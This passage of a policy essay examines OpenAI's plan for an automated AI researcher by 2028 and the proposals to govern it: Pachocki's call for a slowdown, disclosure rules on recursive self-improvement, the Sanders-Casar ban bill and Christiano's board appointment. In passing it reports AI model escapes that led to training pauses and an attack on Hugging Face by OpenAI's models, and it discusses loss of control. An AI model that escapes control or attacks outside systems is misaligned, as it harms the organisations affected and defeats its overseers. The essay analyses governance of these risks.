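- No outside institution is ready to take the staff's place as a check on the leaders.

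Agents can't replace a large organisation yet. In October, OpenAI's agents failed or needed help on about two thirds of jobs that would take a person four to eight hours. The Navier–Stokes proof is the best sign that this could change, but OpenAI's staff steered the agents, and a proof is a much narrower product than a company or government department has to deliver.

The argument that few people would control such a system is stronger. OpenAI's data-centre commitments came to about $1.4 trillion, which very few organisations could match. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, predicts that open models, which anyone can download, will increasingly approach the capabilities of today's most advanced models. That would spread the technology more widely, but the Navier–Stokes proof cost millions of dollars, so somebody with the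 same model and a few processors couldn't have produced it in the same way.

Leaders who want to do something dangerous or illegal usually need many employees to go along with it. In September, Pachocki imagined "a few people operating a large computer" doing what once took thousands of experts. Agents might refuse some orders, but the company that gives the orders also trains the agents. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, includes protection for whistleblowers, but this would do little in a laboratory with hardly any employees.

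### Governments as part of the problem

That leaves outside institutions, above all governments. Heaven objected in the interview that governments may be part of the problem. He cited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Pachocki replied that he felt responsible but OpenAI couldn't settle the matter alone.

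The example supports Heaven's point. A company's restrictions are a weak check on a government that can take its business to a competitor, whatever terms the competitor gets. An automated researcher would make this worse, because a government that wanted a new weapon could get much of the research done without recruiting hundreds of scientists who might object.

Pachocki is right that one company shouldn't decide this for everybody. But OpenAI does decide whom it sells to and what its agents may work on, so his answer left out much that the company controls. In his September essay, he says that people need to find ways to prevent "extreme concentration of power", but he doesn't suggest any.

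The measures Pachocki proposes mostly aim to keep AI under human control, which is a different problem from preventing concentrated power. A perfectly obedient automated researcher could pass every safety test and still concentrate power in its owners' hands, because it would do what they asked. Pachocki wants models to hold human values as well as follow instructions, and such a model might refuse to help someone seize power. But people at the company would still choose which values to teach it and judge whether it had learned them.

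### Pachocki's call for a slowdown

By September, Pachocki was asking governments for much more than he had in March. He wrote that no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for long, because none was good enough yet at aligning and monitoring its models. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards that a company must meet before it develops more capable models.

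Companies already set rules of this kind for themselves, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Pachocki wanted to turn them into requirements that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also wanted governments to make international coordination on AI development a top priority.

Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, pointed out that OpenAI had published its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays on the same day. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an "existential debate" inside OpenAI about how far and how fast the race could safely go.

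Mink's complaint in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that the plan needed specifics is fair. Pachocki didn't say what evidence would meet a safety standard, who would set that standard, or how long a slowdown might last. He also didn't say whether OpenAI would give up its March 2028 date, which the company repeated that day.

A workable rule would also have to specify what a company must stop doing. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, most of the processors this freed were soon used for other models. OpenAI sensibly concluded that any discussion of the pace of AI should cover what happens to computing power under new restrictions.

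Three days after the essay, Lehane, from OpenAI's policy staff, took up the call, writing that safety should come first if the company couldn't meet certain safety bars without slowing its progress. OpenAI's actions are some evidence that it meant this. It had paused some of its training for two weeks from 20 July, and it stopped training its most advanced models again from 20 September to 1 October. But both times it was reacting to an escape, and neither Lehane nor Pachocki committed OpenAI to a longer slowdown before something went wrong.

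### The charge that his case is circular

Kahn called Pachocki's argument circular because Pachocki's answer to the danger of powerful AI was more powerful AI. Kahn also found the argument somewhat contradictory, since Pachocki wanted a slowdown as well.

Kahn quoted Pachocki as writing that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive systems", but left out the next words in the essay, "against the dangers posed by other AI". The omission is important because Pachocki's argument is that other people will build or misuse dangerous AI whatever OpenAI does, and that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. That reasoning is no more circular than a country buying fighter aircraft because its neighbour has them.

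The argument for building stronger AI as protection against "other AI" has the usual weakness of an arms race. OpenAI's models are "other AI" to everyone else, as Hugging Face discovered in July. If every company builds a stronger model to protect itself from the rest, each new model adds to the danger used to justify the next one.

Pachocki seems to understand this, since he separates what OpenAI must do to stay at the frontier from what researchers should do together. A company doesn't contradict itself by racing while asking everyone to slow down, but that position is also convenient for a company near the front.

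The essay is less helpful about what to do when the two aims conflict. OpenAI might think it needs a stronger model to stop attacks by others' agents, but be unable to monitor that model well enough to meet the safety bar. Pachocki writes that confidence in safety has to constrain scaling, which suggests that OpenAI should wait. But he also regards defence as the best reason to hurry. He warns against letting defence become "an excuse for recklessness" but doesn't explain how to tell when it has.

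Existing models may be good enough for some of the defensive work. Pachocki describes a "narrow window" for using the best available models to secure critical systems, and using them doesn't require a new training run. A pause in training could therefore give defenders time to catch up, if attackers didn't get better models in the meantime. If competitors are six months behind and keep training, a four-month pause by the leading companies would cut their lead to two months. This makes the need for defence a better argument for a coordinated slowdown than for one company stopping alone.

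Pachocki's essay answers the charge of circularity but only partly answers the charge of contradiction. It explains why someone might want both stronger AI and a slowdown, but not which should take priority when the two conflict.

### Making companies track self-improvement

OpenAI wants the law to require it and its competitors to track their progress towards RSI in public. Its June blueprint explains how this might work:

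- Companies would publish how they track their progress, leaving out trade secrets and sensitive security information.
- They would share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models.
- Outside assessors with a CAISI certificate would check the measurements periodically, and would also look at how companies use their most capable models internally.

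The internal checks are essential for an automated researcher because it would work inside OpenAI. A test required only before a model's public release could come months after the system had started improving its successors.

None of this would let the government stop the project. Even for public releases, CAISI would recommend precautions and "not … approve or block deployments". If it missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, companies could go ahead without penalty. If tests suggested that a model was too dangerous to release, the blueprint would leave the decision to the company, which would have to publish the findings and how it responded. This isn't very reassuring, and a commentary reproduced by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* found it unclear what should happen in such a case.

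The timetable is another problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that borrows the blueprint's title, argues that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Congress would have to fund CAISI, which would then need to hire experts, get access to secure computing, work out how to measure RSI and certify the assessors. OpenAI itself recommends doing this in phases. In December 2026, only about fifteen months remained before the company's target date, so the automated researcher could easily be ready before the people who are supposed to assess it are in place.

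Lehane argued that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because laboratories currently write most of their own rules. They would reduce the laboratories' rule-making power, but they wouldn't change who owns the data centres or who gives the agents their orders.

The blueprint would also override state laws that cover the same risks. OpenAI says it will keep supporting state laws until Congress acts, and in September it endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors. Lehane acknowledged that the company had declined to endorse some of them but changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

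Disclosure is still worth having because legislators, whether they want to slow AI research or leave it alone, currently depend on figures that companies choose to publish. OpenAI also warns that, without shared measurements, companies and countries could find it harder to judge when they need more safeguards, and might compete more intensely as a result.

### Proposals for a ban

Some American politicians want to ban the work rather than measure it. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack and said a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" shouldn't decide the future of humanity. It also reminded OpenAI of its promise to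 halt development if its systems became too dangerous, and said no company had taken meaningful steps to keep such promises.

That was a little unfair to OpenAI after its pause in July, though its other research had mostly continued.

#### What the bill would forbid

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced on 23 September used a narrower definition. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), that definition covered systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

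The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build advanced AI.

An automated researcher would gradually weaken a limit of this kind, because one of its main jobs would be to make training cheaper. Suppose a model needs $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations today, and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year. After $t$ years it needs

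$$5 \times 10^{25} \times 3^{-t}$$

operations, which falls below the limit after about 18 months. If automated research doubled the rate of software progress, it would take about nine months. The department would have to keep lowering the threshold or find a better one.

The part of the bill that matters most for OpenAI is a ban on systems with certain traits, regardless of how much computing they use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or using a system with even one of them, including inside a company. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, which closely describes OpenAI's 2028 goal.

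#### The critics

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would punish people for what a system might do instead of for harm it had done. It pointed out that the sponsors had said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. It also objected that the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

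Reason is probably right about the wording. Sanders and Casar might reply that they want to stop today's most advanced work, but they presented that part as a temporary pause, while the ban on precursor traits has no end date. Their plan does let the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removing AI research skills would be difficult because many of them are also useful for ordinary programming, but it may be possible, since Anthropic has limited one of its models' abilities in AI research.

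Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, took a position between OpenAI's and the sponsors' in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He supports a government agency for AI and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. The sponsors also want the United States to seek international agreements, but American companies would have to stop before other countries had agreed to anything.

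Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also favour reforming institutions. That approach would probably leave OpenAI free to pursue its goal and rely on stronger institutions to deal with the effects.

#### A narrower ban

In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, a day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Reason reports that he later called a "skinny bill" against RSI an important priority for the next Congress and thought it might win Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the bill he had already introduced with Sanders, which mentions RSI only once and never defines it.

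Whether OpenAI could continue under a ban on RSI would depend on how the ban defined the term. In June, the company described RSI as AI speeding up the development of AI, and said it saw early signs of this in existing systems. A ban on that would cover much of its researchers' daily work. In September, Lehane wrote about "fully autonomous" RSI, in which AI systems independently produce one generation after another. He said this wasn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe. A ban on this kind of RSI would still let OpenAI build its automated researcher, as long as people kept supervising it.

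A good law would probably fall between the two, perhaps by limiting how many steps AI systems may carry out without human approval when building a new model. Inspectors would then need to know who had approved which steps, so even a narrow ban would depend on the kind of access OpenAI's disclosure plan would provide.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, announced plans for a temporary ban on "recursive AI" as part of a broader bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). The ban would raise the same problem of definition, but a mistake would be easier to undo because the ban would be temporary.

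| Proposal | What it would mean for the 2028 goal | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pachocki's shared safety bars | OpenAI might have to delay until it could show that the system was safe | A proposal, though OpenAI has paused some work by itself |
| OpenAI's disclosure rules | The project could continue, with outsiders checking its progress | A proposal, though OpenAI publishes some figures voluntarily |
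| Sanders and Casar's bill | Illegal to build, own or use | Introduced in September, not law |
| Casar's ban on RSI | Depends on the definition | An idea for the next Congress |
| Khanna's temporary ban | Probably a delay, depending on the definition | Announced in September |

Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described the bill's likely support as unclear, but presented the bill as a sign that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. On the day Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, technology executives were themselves urging the United Nations to act, according to the headline of Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

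### Christiano joins the board

None of these measures is in force, so OpenAI largely decides whether to continue or stop. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board in September 2026. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety throughout OpenAI. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), the committee makes the final decision on releasing new models. That would give it more power over OpenAI than the company's blueprint would give CAISI.

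Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the company and the foundation. But he is only a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

Bug.hr's *OpenAI imenovao istaknutog kritičara Paula Christiana u upravni odbor* ("OpenAI appoints prominent critic Paul Christiano to its board") quotes a post in which Christiano warned of a significant risk that rapid acceleration could very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He was joining the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce it substantially if it met the challenge.

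Bug.hr thought the appointment could be either a sincere attempt to address the risks or a public relations move to calm critics. If OpenAI only wanted good publicity, he was an odd choice, given what he said about the company when he joined. But a company can benefit from having a well-known critic on its board even if it seldom follows his advice.

Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were recruiting senior officials to influence regulation. Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the agency that OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen. He has promised to stay out of its work on OpenAI and its evaluations of any company's models. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also keeps one of CAISI's best-known experts from the work that OpenAI says the agency should do more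 of.
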